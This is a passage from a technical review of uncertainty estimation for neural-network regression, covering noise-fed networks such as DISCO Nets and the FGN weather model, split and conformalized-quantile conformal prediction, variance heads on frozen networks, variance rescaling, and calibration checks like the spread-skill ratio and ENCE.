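| Energy | 1.21 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | −1.14 | −1.34 | −1.22 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.38 |
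| Naval propulsion | −4.45 | −6.49 | −6.24 | −6.72 | −6.65 | −6.51 |
| Power plant | 2.81 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 2.62 | 2.66 | 2.57 |
| Protein | 2.87 | 2.66 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Wine | 0.93 | 0.91 | −3.48 | −5.11 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Yacht | 1.25 | −0.02 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.07 | −0.16 |

The five noise-fed networks had the best score on five datasets and beat the ordinary ensemble on all nine, though on the concrete and naval data the difference was within the margin of error. A single noise-fed network beat a single mixture network on six datasets. The pooled samples also had or tied for the lowest root mean squared error on every dataset except yacht.

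Some of these comparisons can mislead. The dropout scores come from earlier work that used one hidden layer, while the other networks have two, so the smaller network may explain part of dropout's worse scores. The ensemble's score on the yacht data depended on its activation function, the nonlinear step in each unit. With the activation function that the noise-fed networks use, the ensemble scored −0.32, better than their −0.16. The mixture networks' huge lead on the wine data means little, because the outcome takes only six values and the mixture's components can collapse onto them. Kelen and colleagues call log-likelihood unreliable for such data.

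The whole benchmark took about 1.6 hours for the mixture network, 3.4 for one noise-fed network, 5.3 for the ordinary ensemble, 11 for five noise-fed networks and nearly 27 for the Bayesian mixture network. The five noise-fed networks improved on the ordinary ensemble but took about twice as much computation.

To check calibration, Kelen and colleagues counted how many test outcomes fell below each predicted percentile. The counts matched the percentiles well on seven datasets. On the yacht and naval data, the pooled forecasts were underconfident, meaning their samples spread too widely. The training data showed the same mismatch, which rules out overfitting. Kelen and colleagues suspect a training setting, such as too large a learning rate.

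When they reran DISCO Nets on the same data, raising γ from 0 to ½ improved the log-likelihood on seven datasets, often by a lot. On the power plant data, for example, the average negative log-likelihood fell from 3.54 to 2.71. The two exceptions were again yacht and naval. Outcomes in both are almost fully predictable from the inputs, so the correct spread is tiny, and a network that starts with widely scattered samples has to shrink them nearly to a point. The reward for spread seems to make this shrinking harder, although in theory it doesn't move the optimum.

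### How much data and how many samples the method needs

Until recently, the theory said little about how quickly such a network approaches the true distribution. Chai and colleagues give an answer for a single numerical outcome. They measure the error by the squared difference between the predicted and true shares of outcomes below each value, added up over all values and averaged over inputs. With high probability, this error is at most a constant times

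a + s + √(s / (m₁m₂)) + o

Here a is the error of the best network of the given size, and s is the statistical error from limited data, roughly the squared product of the network's width and depth divided by the number of training examples. Training makes m₁ passes through the data and draws m₂ noise samples per example in each pass. The last term, o, is how far training ends above the lowest possible loss.

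The bound depends on m₁ and m₂ only through their product, so two noise samples per example are enough if training makes many passes through the data with fresh noise. As this product rose in a simulation with 2,000 examples, the error fell and then leveled off, as the bound predicts.

How fast the error falls depends on the structure of the problem. With N training examples, the rate is about N^(−2γ/(2γ+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here γ, which is unrelated to the γ in DISCO Nets, is the smoothness of the hardest step in calculating the quantiles, divided by the number of variables in that step. With 50 inputs and a smoothness of 2 in every step, γ is 2/51 if the quantiles depend on all the inputs and the probability level in one inseparable step. Ten times as much data then lowers the guaranteed error by a factor of only 1.2. If the calculation breaks down into steps with two variables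 each, γ is 1 and the factor is 4.6. The steps don't have to be known in advance.

The bound doesn't show that gradient descent will find a good network, because it just includes the training error o as an added term. In practice, more samples per step can help. On the protein data, Kelen and colleagues got an average negative log-likelihood of 2.22 when training with 100 samples and 2.66 with two, although two samples did slightly better on the small Boston housing dataset. Networks trained with two samples took longer to converge, and the total running time fell only from 3.4 to 2.3 hours.

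### A weather model trained on two samples at a time

The largest test of this approach so far is FGN, a global weather model from Google DeepMind. Weather forecasters need many possible futures rather than one average, and forecasting centers get them by running physics-based models repeatedly with small changes. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price et al., 2025) describes how FGN produces these possible futures from noise.

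FGN takes the two most recent states of the atmosphere and predicts the roughly 87 million numbers that describe the state six hours later. Each prediction becomes part of the next input, and 60 steps make a 15-day forecast. At each step, the network also receives 32 random numbers, which enter through layers that rescale its internal signals. The same 32 numbers apply at every location. Alet and colleagues point out that this amounts to randomly changing the network's weights. FGN's randomness therefore enters through the weights, as in the networks of the second view, but its loss makes that randomness represent the scatter of outcomes.

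In training, each example passes through the network twice, with a different noise vector each time, and the loss is the corrected CRPS, averaged over all variables and locations. Alet and colleagues trained four such networks separately to account for model uncertainty. Each network produces 14 forecasts, for 56 in total.

They compared FGN with GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model that had outperformed the leading physics-based ensemble. Each model made 56 forecasts for each starting time in 2023. FGN had the better CRPS on 99.9 percent of the targets, which are combinations of a weather variable, an altitude and a lead time. The average improvement was 6.5 percent and the largest was 18 percent. FGN's ensemble mean also had a lower error on every target, and the spread of its forecasts generally matched their errors well.

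Not all of this improvement comes from the loss. FGN is an ensemble of networks with about 180 million parameters each, while GenCast is a single network with 57 million. Alet and colleagues therefore trained a single smaller FGN network with GenCast's capacity and 12-hour time step, and without training over several forecast steps. It matched or beat GenCast on 91 percent of targets, by 2.7 percent on average. Training over several steps raised these figures to 99.8 and 4 percent. Well over a third of the full improvement remains without the larger networks, the ensemble or training over several steps.

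### How a loss on single locations can give coherent maps

FGN's loss scores each location on its own, so it gives the two forecasts for the neighboring towns the same score. A separate model for each location could minimize this loss and still produce maps with rain scattered at random. Yet FGN's maps are largely coherent. When Alet and colleagues averaged the weather over regions of various sizes before scoring it, FGN's CRPS was 8.7 percent better than GenCast's. For wind speed, which depends on two wind components that FGN predicts separately, it was 4.8 percent better.

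The likely explanation is the small amount of noise. All variation among one network's maps for a given input comes from 32 numbers, and these affect every location through the same weights. In the example of the towns, suppose the only noise is one number z between 0 and 1. The simplest function that gives each town an even chance of rain makes both wet when z is above ½. Another function could make their weather independent, for example by making the first town wet when z is above ½ and the second wet when z is between ¼ and ½ or above ¾. Both functions have the same loss, but the second is more complicated, and training tends to find simpler ones.

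Alet and colleagues present this explanation partly as speculation, and it is not a guarantee. The constraint works for weather because conditions in nearby places vary together, but it may be too tight. Some humidity maps show faint honeycomb patterns that follow the network's internal grid, and they suspect that the small noise vector forces false connections between neighboring points. They suggest trying slightly more noise.

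GenCast produces coherent maps with a diffusion model, trained directly to match the distribution of whole maps. The model starts from a map of pure noise and refines it in many passes, while FGN needs only one pass per time step. A 15-day FGN forecast takes just under a minute on a single processor, about an eighth of GenCast's time, even though FGN's network is larger and computes twice as many time steps.

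### Densities, rare outcomes and model uncertainty

A mean-variance network describes its whole distribution in one pass, but a noise-fed network gives only one sample per pass. A few samples may be enough to estimate a rough mean, but an extreme percentile needs hundreds or thousands, and the user has to draw a new set for every input.

The samples don't provide a density either. Kelen and colleagues had to estimate one by placing a small bump around each of 1,000 samples and adding the bumps up. The resulting log-likelihood depends partly on how wide the bumps are. Chai and colleagues prove that densities estimated this way also approach the true ones, but more slowly than the share of samples below each value approaches the true probability. The town that fears a flood hardly needs a density, because it can count the samples above 50 mm.

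Rare outcomes are a more serious problem. Even if a forecast correctly gives an event a probability of 1 percent, there is a 57 percent chance that none of 56 samples will include it. Samples in such regions are just as scarce during training, so the network may learn them only coarsely. Weighted samples are meant to help. In a test where networks had to reproduce the brightness of each row of the Mona Lisa as a distribution, weights alone helped little, but a version that output several weighted samples per pass reproduced fine detail. On the UCI data, however, that version was often worse than the simple weighted network.

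Finally, the noise represents scatter in the data, not doubt about the prediction rule. The loss compares samples with outcomes only at the training inputs, so it doesn't make the samples spread out where there are no examples. Kanazawa and Gupta confirmed in experiments that DISCO Nets fail to capture model uncertainty, and tried oscillating activation functions as a remedy. Kelen and colleagues, like the developers of FGN, train several networks and pool their samples. This improved the log-likelihood on all nine UCI datasets except naval, where the forecasts were already too wide.

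## Fourth view: keep the point prediction and measure its errors afterwards

The first three views require developers to train or run a network in a special way. Supporters of the fourth view leave an ordinary network unchanged and estimate the spread from its errors on held-out data.

Squared-error training already estimates the conditional mean well, so there is little reason to change it. Held-out errors are also the most direct evidence of how far outcomes fall from predictions, because they include both the scatter of the outcomes and the network's mistakes about the mean. A network that learns its own uncertainty can get it wrong for the same reasons that it gets predictions wrong, as Solano-Carrillo (2021) points out in *Can a single neuron learn predictive uncertainty?* Measuring errors afterwards also requires no retraining. Jordahn and colleagues considered retraining infeasible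 for the chemistry models UMA and AllScAIP, each trained on at least 100 million molecules.

### Split conformal prediction

The best-known method of this kind, split conformal prediction, turns point predictions into intervals. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, set out the algorithm, which for a 90 percent interval has five steps:

1. Split the data at random into a training part and a held-out part.
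2. Train the network on the training part only.
3. Compute the absolute error, |y − f(x)|, for each of the n held-out cases.
4. Sort these errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it d.
5. For a new input x, give the interval from f(x) − d to f(x) + d.

With 99 held-out errors, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 40,000 dollars, a flat with a predicted price of 280,000 gets an interval from 240,000 to 320,000.

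The method assumes that the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution is the same in whatever order the cases are put. If there are no ties, the new flat's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It is at most d exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, so the interval has a 90 percent probability of containing the price. In general, if α is the acceptable share of misses, coverage (the probability that the interval contains the outcome) is at least 1 − α. Without ties, it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

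This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the network. A bad network gets wide intervals, but they still have the right coverage. The argument does require exchangeability, which holds for independent draws from one distribution but not for prices from before and after a market crash.

The errors must come from held-out data. Lei and colleagues warn that intervals based on training errors can contain the true outcome far less often than they should. The original form of conformal prediction avoids holding out data by retraining the model for every candidate outcome of every new input, which is hardly practical for a neural network.

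With only eight held-out errors, the 90 percent interval has to be infinitely wide, because the formula uses the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist. The guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets. The true coverage for any one set typically differs from 90 percent by about 3 percentage points with 99 errors and about 1 point with 999.

### One width for every input

The interval has the same width everywhere, even if the amount of noise varies between inputs. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for half the inputs and 3 for the other half, and the network predicts every mean correctly. With plenty of held-out data, the 90 percent interval extends about 3.85 on either side of the prediction.

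| Inputs | Coverage with 3.85 on either side | Distance needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet half (standard deviation 1) | 99.99% | 1.64 |
| Noisy half (standard deviation 3) | 80% | 4.93 |
| All | 90% | 3.29 on average |

The average coverage is correct, but in the noisy half one outcome in five falls outside its interval, and in the quiet half the intervals are more than twice as wide as they need to be.

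The method does worse on the weather example. Suppose drizzle days and storm days are equally common and the network predicts 10 mm for both. The error is 0 on half of all days, 10 mm on 45 percent and 90 mm on 5 percent. The 90 percent interval runs from 0 to 20 mm every day. It contains the actual rainfall on 95 percent of days but misses every fall of 100 mm, so it doesn't help the town decide when to hire pumps.

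### Dividing the errors by a predicted spread

One remedy is to measure each error relative to the spread expected for that input. Lei and colleagues train a second model to predict the average absolute error, s(x). They divide every held-out error by s(x), take d from the sorted ratios, and give the interval f(x) ± d × s(x). The rank argument also applies to the ratios, so average coverage is still guaranteed.

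In the two-noise example, a correct s(x) gives the ideal distances of 1.64 and 4.93. If the second model predicts spreads in the ratio 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 3, the distances are about 2.09 and 4.18. Coverage is then 96 percent in the quiet half and 84 percent in the noisy half. Average coverage is still 90 percent, so the error in the predicted spread can't be detected from the average alone.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 points from a sine curve whose noise grew from left to right. Both kinds of interval covered about 90 percent of new outcomes, but scaling reduced the average width from 1.247 to 1.105 and kept coverage near 90 percent along the whole curve. If the noise is equal everywhere, scaling usually makes the intervals slightly wider, because estimating s(x) adds error.

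The function s(x) is fitted to errors on the training half. If a large network's training errors are too close to zero for this, developers need to fit s(x) on another set of unseen data, separate from the data used to compute d.

The average absolute error can also be the wrong measure of spread. *Regression Trees for Fast and Adaptive Prediction Intervals* (2024) shows this with data where the average error is constant but the error quantiles vary. Suppose the absolute error is always 1 at some inputs, while at others it is 0 five times out of six and 6 the rest of the time. The average is 1 in both groups, so scaling by it changes nothing. If the groups are equally common, the 90 percent interval extends 1 on either side of the prediction, which covers every outcome in the first group and 83 percent in the second.

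Yu, Ho and Wang (2025), in *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, take the predicted spread from Monte Carlo dropout, approximate Bayesian sampling or the distance to the nearest training points, rather than from a second model of the errors. The fourth view can therefore be combined with the others. If the dropout spread is too large or too small overall, d corrects it, but the spread still has to be larger where errors are larger.

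### Conformalized quantiles

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, start from a model that predicts two quantiles, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles, and then correct the interval between them. For each held-out case they compute

E = max(lower quantile − y, y − upper quantile)

E is positive if the outcome lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. For a predicted interval from 250 to 310, a price of 316 gives E = 6 and a price of 300 gives E = −10. With 99 held-out cases, both ends move outward by the 90th smallest value of E. If that value is 4, the interval widens to 246–314. If it is −3, the interval narrows to 253–307.

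The correction matters because the raw quantiles of neural networks can cover far too few outcomes, as Romano and colleagues found. In a simulation using random forests on data with uneven noise and outliers, all three conformal methods covered about 91 percent of outcomes. The fixed-width intervals were 2.91 wide, while the average width was 2.86 with scaled errors and 1.99 with conformalized quantiles.

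*Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (Simm, Hoose and Beucler, 2026) compares fixed-width intervals with conformalized quantiles on networks that approximate a weather model's calculations of six cloud processes, such as the melting and freezing of precipitation. The rates of these processes span several orders of magnitude. The table gives the lowest and highest coverage among the six, with a target of 90 percent.

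| Intervals from neural networks | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed width, conformal | 87.6% | 91.4% |
| Raw quantiles | 83.7% | 95.7% |
| Conformalized quantiles | 89.0% | 90.6% |

The conformalized quantiles also gave more consistent intervals for small and large rates. Simm and colleagues suggest that the remaining shortfalls could be due to chance or to mild violations of exchangeability. Chance is an unlikely explanation for coverage of 87.6 percent, because with 1.6 million held-out cases and as many test cases, independent sampling would move the coverage by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. The held-out cases came from simulated days in 2022 and the test cases from 2023, so the weather probably differed.

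Conformalized quantiles require training a quantile model, which gives up one advantage of the fourth view. In the cloud study, the midpoint between the two quantiles was a less accurate point prediction than the ordinary network's output for five of the six processes. For the evaporation of rain, the midpoint's R² was 0.66, compared with 0.98 for the ordinary network. The comparison puts the midpoint at a disadvantage because it isn't trained to match the mean, but the results suggest keeping the original network for point predictions.

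### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

These remedies improve coverage for individual inputs without guaranteeing it. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain the difference between average and individual coverage with the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If the doctor's ranges have 95 percent coverage on average, they could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. Each patient would prefer a range with 95 percent coverage for people exactly like them.

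No useful method can promise this for every possible distribution. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vladimir Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman: if a method guarantees coverage at almost every input without assuming anything about the distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that doesn't repeat. Floor area is continuous, so the data almost never include another flat of exactly 83.27 m². Unless one assumes that similar flats have similar prices, flats of that size could have any price, so the interval has to allow for any price.

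Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least 10 percent of the population. A crude way to meet it is to use intervals with 99.5 percent coverage. These miss at most 0.5 percent of the population, so even if all the misses fall in one such group, they affect at most 5 percent of it. With Gaussian errors, these intervals are 43 percent wider than ordinary 95 percent intervals. The paper's main theorem shows that when inputs are continuous, no method with this guarantee can produce meaningfully narrower intervals on average.

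The difficulty comes from requiring coverage in every possible group, including arbitrary collections of dissimilar people. For a few groups chosen in advance, a developer can run split conformal prediction separately in each. In the two-noise example, this gives 1.64 for the quiet half and 4.93 for the noisy half. Each group needs its own held-out errors, at least nine for a 90 percent interval. Barber and colleagues also give a method for overlapping groups, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient. It uses the widest interval required by any group the patient belongs to, and it works well if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of held-out data.

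The theorem rules out a guarantee without assumptions, but it doesn't prevent good coverage in practice. Lei and colleagues prove that if the noise is the same everywhere and the network approaches the true mean, even fixed-width intervals approach the right coverage at almost every input. Researchers have since looked for guarantees between these extremes. For example, *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites an approximate guarantee for individual inputs that holds if the errors follow a mixture distribution.

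### A variance head on a frozen network

Jordahn and colleagues use held-out data to learn a predictive distribution instead of an interval. They freeze a network trained for point predictions and add a linear variance head, which calculates a variance from the outputs of the network's layers:

σ²(x) = softplus(w₁ · z₁(x) + … + w_L · z_L(x))

Here z₁ to z_L are the outputs of the layers and w₁ to w_L are the new weights. The softplus function, log(1 + eᵃ), keeps the variance positive. Training adjusts only the new weights, to minimize the Gaussian negative log-likelihood on held-out data. Using the inner layers recovers information about spread that the last layer may have lost.

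In their preferred version, each layer has its own head, and the predictive distribution is an equally weighted mixture of the resulting Gaussians. The Gaussians all have the same mean, so the point prediction doesn't change.

The main test was to predict ten properties of small molecules in the QM9 dataset. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better, for six of those properties and for two other datasets. It compares the variance heads with the best of four jointly trained mean-variance networks, whose variances Jordahn and colleagues rescaled on the same held-out data.

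| Quantity to predict | Best jointly trained network | Variance heads on a frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| Polarizability | −1.40 | −1.04 |
| Energy of the highest occupied orbital | −1.94 | −1.96 |
| Heat capacity | −2.03 | −2.04 |
| Internal energy at absolute zero | −2.98 | −3.46 |
| Enthalpy | −2.94 | −3.46 |
| Free energy | −2.90 | −3.16 |
| Age from a photograph | 3.32 | 3.25 |
| House prices in California | 0.43 | 0.52 |

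The heads had the best average on nine of the ten molecular properties, but several margins were no larger than the variation between training runs. The large gains were for internal energy at two temperatures, enthalpy and free energy. These four quantities are closely related, so the gains on them aren't independent.

Joint training did clearly better on polarizability. The frozen network had an average absolute error of 0.077, compared with 0.043 for the best jointly trained network, and a variance head can't correct a bad mean. The point predictions were about equally accurate on the California data, so the jointly trained network must have described the spread better.

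The results also weaken one argument for the fourth view. Networks trained with β-NLL, the reweighted Gaussian loss, had slightly more accurate means than the frozen network on most of the molecular properties. Jordahn and colleagues used the accuracy of the mean to decide when to stop all training. They suspect that earlier studies found less accurate means because those studies used the likelihood instead, which can get worse while the mean is still improving.

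The heads need little held-out data. For one of the internal energies, the mixture beat the jointly trained networks with only 200 held-out molecules, about 0.2 percent of the size of the training set. Single heads were much more sensitive than the mixture to the amount of held-out data.

### Rescaling the predicted variance

The jointly trained networks did well in this comparison only because they also used held-out data. Their variances had collapsed during training, for the reason given under the first view. Jordahn and colleagues corrected this by multiplying all the predicted variances by one number, chosen using the held-out data. With the ordinary Gaussian loss, this lowered the average negative log-likelihood on test data from 28.5 to −2.93 for internal energy at absolute zero, and from 281 to −1.94 for the energy of the highest occupied orbital. The collapse was much milder on the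 tabular data, probably because training stopped before the networks fitted their examples exactly.

Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, credit this method, called variance scaling, to Levi and colleagues. It replaces σ²(x) with γσ²(x). Under the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, the best factor is

γ = average of (y − μ(x))² / σ²(x) over the held-out data

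The improvement from 28.5 to −2.93 corresponds to a γ of roughly 70, so the errors were typically about eight times the stated standard deviation.

Rescaling corrects the predicted variances when they are all wrong by the same factor. Suppose a network predicts variances of 40 for the smaller flats and 360 for the larger ones, when the true values are 80 and 720. Then γ is 2, and both variances become correct. If the network instead predicts 80 and 240, and both sizes are equally common, γ is again 2, but the rescaled variances are 160 and 480, which is twice the true value for the smaller flats and a third below it for the larger ones.

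Rescaling by a single factor cannot make a constant variance depend on the input. On the four related energies, the jointly trained variances were nearly constant and remained so after rescaling, which helps explain why the variance heads did so much better there. If the predicted mean is biased, rescaling widens the distribution without moving its center.

Isotonic regression is more flexible, because it learns a curve from predicted variances to squared errors that can take any shape as long as it never falls. It can correct the 80 and 240 in the example, but not a network that gives the quieter flats the higher variance. In the tests by Jordahn and colleagues, it generally didn't improve results significantly. It improved the score of the ordinary Gaussian loss on the California data from 0.55 to 0.42, but it overfitted on the photographs, where the score of β-NLL worsened from 3.32 to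 6.57.

Whether recalibration appears to help can also depend on the metric. Wibbeke and colleagues compared calibration metrics on real and synthetic data and found that they often gave conflicting results for the same recalibrated predictions, so a developer could choose whichever metric showed an improvement.

Rescaling can't change the shape of the distribution either. Averaged over the ten molecular properties and three other datasets, the rescaled β-NLL networks' 99 percent intervals covered 98.0 percent of outcomes, which is too few, and their 80 percent intervals covered 88.5 percent, which is too many. This pattern is typical when real errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian. A larger γ would improve coverage at the 99 percent level but worsen it at the 80 percent level.

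Conformal prediction avoids this problem by setting the width separately for each level. The table gives averages over the same 13 quantities for 90 percent intervals, with widths relative to the fixed-width conformal interval.

| Method | Coverage | Mean width | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-width conformal | 89.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conformal with errors scaled by a jointly trained variance | 89.7% | 1.11 | 0.86 |
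| β-NLL, rescaled | 93.3% | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| Mixture of variance heads | 94.3% | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| One variance head on all layers | 89.4% | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The single head on all layers came close to the conformal methods here, but its 99 percent intervals covered only 96.9 percent of outcomes. Developers can correct the average coverage by adding a conformal step to any of these variances, but the guarantee requires held-out cases that they haven't used to fit or rescale the variance.

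## Does predicted variance match unexplained variance on held-out data?

We can test any network's predicted variance by checking whether it matches the mean squared error on held-out data. This error is the unexplained variance, which includes both data noise and errors in the predicted mean, so the predicted variance has to cover both.

Suppose the outcomes in a held-out set have a variance of 25 and the network's mean squared error is 9, so 36 percent of the variance is unexplained. Suppose also that noise accounts for 7 of the 9 and errors in the predicted mean account for the other 2. If the network estimates the noise variance perfectly, its average predicted variance is 7, but it is still overconfident because that average would have to be 9 to match the mean squared error.

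The usual summary is the spread-skill ratio, which divides the square root of the average predicted variance by the root mean squared error. The name comes from weather forecasting, where "skill" confusingly means the error of the ensemble mean.

| Forecast | Held-out error | Unexplained share | Average predicted variance | Spread-skill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, matching variance | 9 | 36% | 9 | 1.00 |
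| Network, overconfident | 9 | 36% | 4 | 0.67 |
| Network, underconfident | 9 | 36% | 16 | 1.33 |
| Overall mean for every case | 25 | 100% | 25 | 1.00 |

If a network predicts a standard deviation of 2 but its errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3, the ratio is 0.67 and the network's 90 percent intervals contain only about 73 percent of outcomes. The forecast in the last row of the table has a perfect ratio even though it uses no information about the individual case, so the ratio has to be read together with the unexplained share.

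Averaging the predicted standard deviations also gives a different result from averaging the variances and then taking the square root. If half the cases have a true variance of 1 and half have 9, the standard deviations average 2, but the square root of the average variance is 2.24. Averaging the standard deviations would therefore give a perfect forecast a ratio of predicted spread to root-mean-square error of 0.89 instead of 1.

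### Correcting for the number of ensemble members

When a forecast consists of M sampled outcomes, even a perfect one gives a ratio below 1. Suppose the members and the real outcome are independent draws from the same distribution, with variance σ². The average of the members misses the true mean by a random amount with variance σ²/M, so

expected squared error of the ensemble mean = σ² + σ²/M = σ² (M + 1)/M

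*GenCast* (2023), which describes the weather model of that name, therefore uses the corrected ratio

spread-skill ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × spread / skill

where the spread is the square root of the average ensemble variance, calculated by dividing by M − 1. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), on another weather model, uses the same formula. With five members and a true variance of 9, the expected squared error is 10.8, and the correction raises the ratio from 0.91 to 1.

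| Members | Perfect forecast, no correction | No correction, variance divided by M instead of M − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 56 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), on the partly physics-based model NeuralGCM, instead subtracts the ensemble variance divided by M from the squared error. The two corrections agree only when the forecast is perfect. For example, if an ensemble has five members, a forecast variance of 4 and an unexplained variance of 9 for the exact forecast mean, the measured squared error is 9 + 4/5 = 9.8. Subtracting 0.8 gives the right ratio, √(4/9) = 0.67, while multiplying the variance by 6/5 gives √(4.8/9.8) = 0.70. With small ensembles, the multiplying formula, which is more common, makes an overconfident forecast look slightly better than it is.

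### Why a match on average is weak evidence

*Lost in Latent Space* (2025), a study of networks that imitate physical simulations, notes that a ratio of 1 is necessary for a perfect forecast but not sufficient. A low ratio can result from bias as well as from too little spread. If a forecast has the right variance of 9 but its mean is always 4 too high, the mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25 and the ratio is √(9/25) = 0.6. Shifting the mean down by 4 would correct this forecast, whereas widening it could bring the ratio to 1 but would leave the bias in place.

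Forecasters often remove such biases first, using averages of past forecasts and observations. According to *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024), this step also systematically changes the ratio, because the past record is finite.

Averaging hides more serious failures. Suppose again that half the cases have a true variance of 1 and the other half 9, and that the predicted means are correct. The mean squared error is 5. A network that predicts a variance of 5 for every case has a ratio of 1, but so does a network that predicts 9 for the low-variance cases and 1 for the high-variance ones, which is the worst possible ordering.

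### Grouping by predicted variance

Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, therefore require a match at every level of predicted variance. Among all cases where the network states a variance of 4, the mean squared error should be 4, and likewise for every other value. Since exact values rarely repeat, they sort the test cases by predicted standard deviation and cut the list into groups of equal size. In each group, they compare the root of the average predicted variance with the root mean squared error. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) is the average relative gap:

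ENCE = average over groups of |stated − actual| / stated

For the network with the reversed variances, one group has a stated standard deviation of 3 and an actual error of 1, a gap of 67 percent of the stated value. The other group has a stated standard deviation of 1 and an actual error of 3, a gap of 200 percent. The ENCE is the average of the two gaps, 133 percent, so it reveals the reversal that the overall ratio does not show.

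The ENCE is not enough to identify the problem with the network that always predicts a variance of 5. All its cases have the same predicted variance, so every group mixes quiet and noisy cases and has a mean squared error near 5. For this reason, Levi and colleagues add the coefficient of variation of the predicted standard deviations, which is the standard deviation of those values divided by their mean. It is 0 for the constant forecast and 0.5 for the correct one. But it is also 0.5 for the reversed forecast, so it is useful only alongside the ENCE.

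They tried both measures on a network that locates objects in images by predicting the position, width and height of a box. They trained its variance output on one image collection, rescaled the variances using about 6,000 road scenes, and tested the rescaled variances on about 1,500 other road scenes containing 37,000 objects.

| Quantity | ENCE before rescaling | ENCE after rescaling | Coefficient of variation |
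|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 0.40 |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 0.33 |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 0.38 |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 0.26 |

Before rescaling, errors were larger than the network predicted in every group, but they generally rose with the predicted uncertainty. Multiplying the predicted standard deviations by 1.1 to 1.2 therefore removed much of the gap between predicted and actual errors. The coefficient of variation of the standard deviations didn't change, because they were all scaled by the same factor.

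### The ENCE of a perfect forecast is not zero

Whether an ENCE of 5 percent is good depends on the number of cases in each group. Because that number is limited, each group's observed error differs from its predicted error by chance, and these differences don't cancel because ENCE averages their absolute values. With Gaussian errors, a perfectly calibrated forecast has an expected ENCE of about 13 percent with 20 cases per group, 6 percent with 100, and 2 percent with 1,000.

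Simulation can provide a reference value for the ENCE. The analyst keeps the predicted variances, draws artificial errors with those variances, and calculates the ENCE of the result. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (Pernot, 2024) tested this on nine sets of predictions from chemistry and materials science. The reference value depended strongly on the shape of the simulated errors. With 100 cases per group, it rises from about 6 percent for Gaussian errors to about 8 percent for errors that follow a Student-t distribution with six degrees of freedom. In seven or eight of the nine sets, the real errors were clearly not Gaussian once divided by their predicted standard deviations. Pernot concludes that the ENCE generally can't be used to establish that a forecast is calibrated, and that comparisons should use datasets of the same size and the same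 grouping.

### Standardized errors

Another check divides each error by its predicted standard deviation, then averages the squares of the results. This average should be 1. Developers use the same average as the factor γ to rescale variances after training. Rescaling makes the average exactly 1 on the data used to compute γ, so the check is informative only on other data.

Checking standardized errors gives less influence to extreme predicted variances than the spread-skill ratio does. If 999 cases have a predicted variance of 1 and one case has 1,000, that one case doubles the average predicted variance. If its error is small, the spread-skill ratio is about 1.4, even though every predicted variance may be correct. The case has little effect on the standardized-error check because it supplies only one of the 1,000 errors.

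In *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, Pernot (2024) applied both checks to nine sets of predictions whose variances the developers had already recalibrated. A set passed a check if the check's target value lay within a 95 percent confidence interval, estimated by repeatedly resampling the data. The two checks gave different results for five of the nine sets.

For the energies of 13,885 molecules, the typical error was 26 percent larger than the typical stated standard deviation. The confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 68 percent, so the predictions narrowly failed this check. They clearly passed a second check, with an average squared standardized error of 0.97 and an interval from 0.94 to 1.01, which includes the ideal value of 1. One set of predictions about perovskites, a family of crystals, passed the first check but failed the second. Its typical error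 was 5.5 percent smaller than stated, which leans towards underconfidence but is close enough to pass. Its squared standardized errors were 23 percent too large on average, which indicates overconfidence.

Very large predicted variances explained much of the disagreement. When Pernot removed the 5 percent of cases with the largest stated uncertainties, the checks agreed notably better on three of the five sets. Simulations supported this explanation. On perfectly calibrated data, each check should accept 95 percent of the samples. When the variances had extremely heavy tails, the standardized check still accepted 95 percent, but the comparison of average variance with average error accepted fewer than 80 percent. When the standardized errors themselves had very heavy tails, both checks became unreliable, and the acceptance rate fell to 65 percent.

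The two checks agreed on only 14 of 33 further datasets of material properties. The check based on standardized errors is the safer of the two, but a few outliers can still determine its result.

### Counting outcomes inside 95 percent intervals

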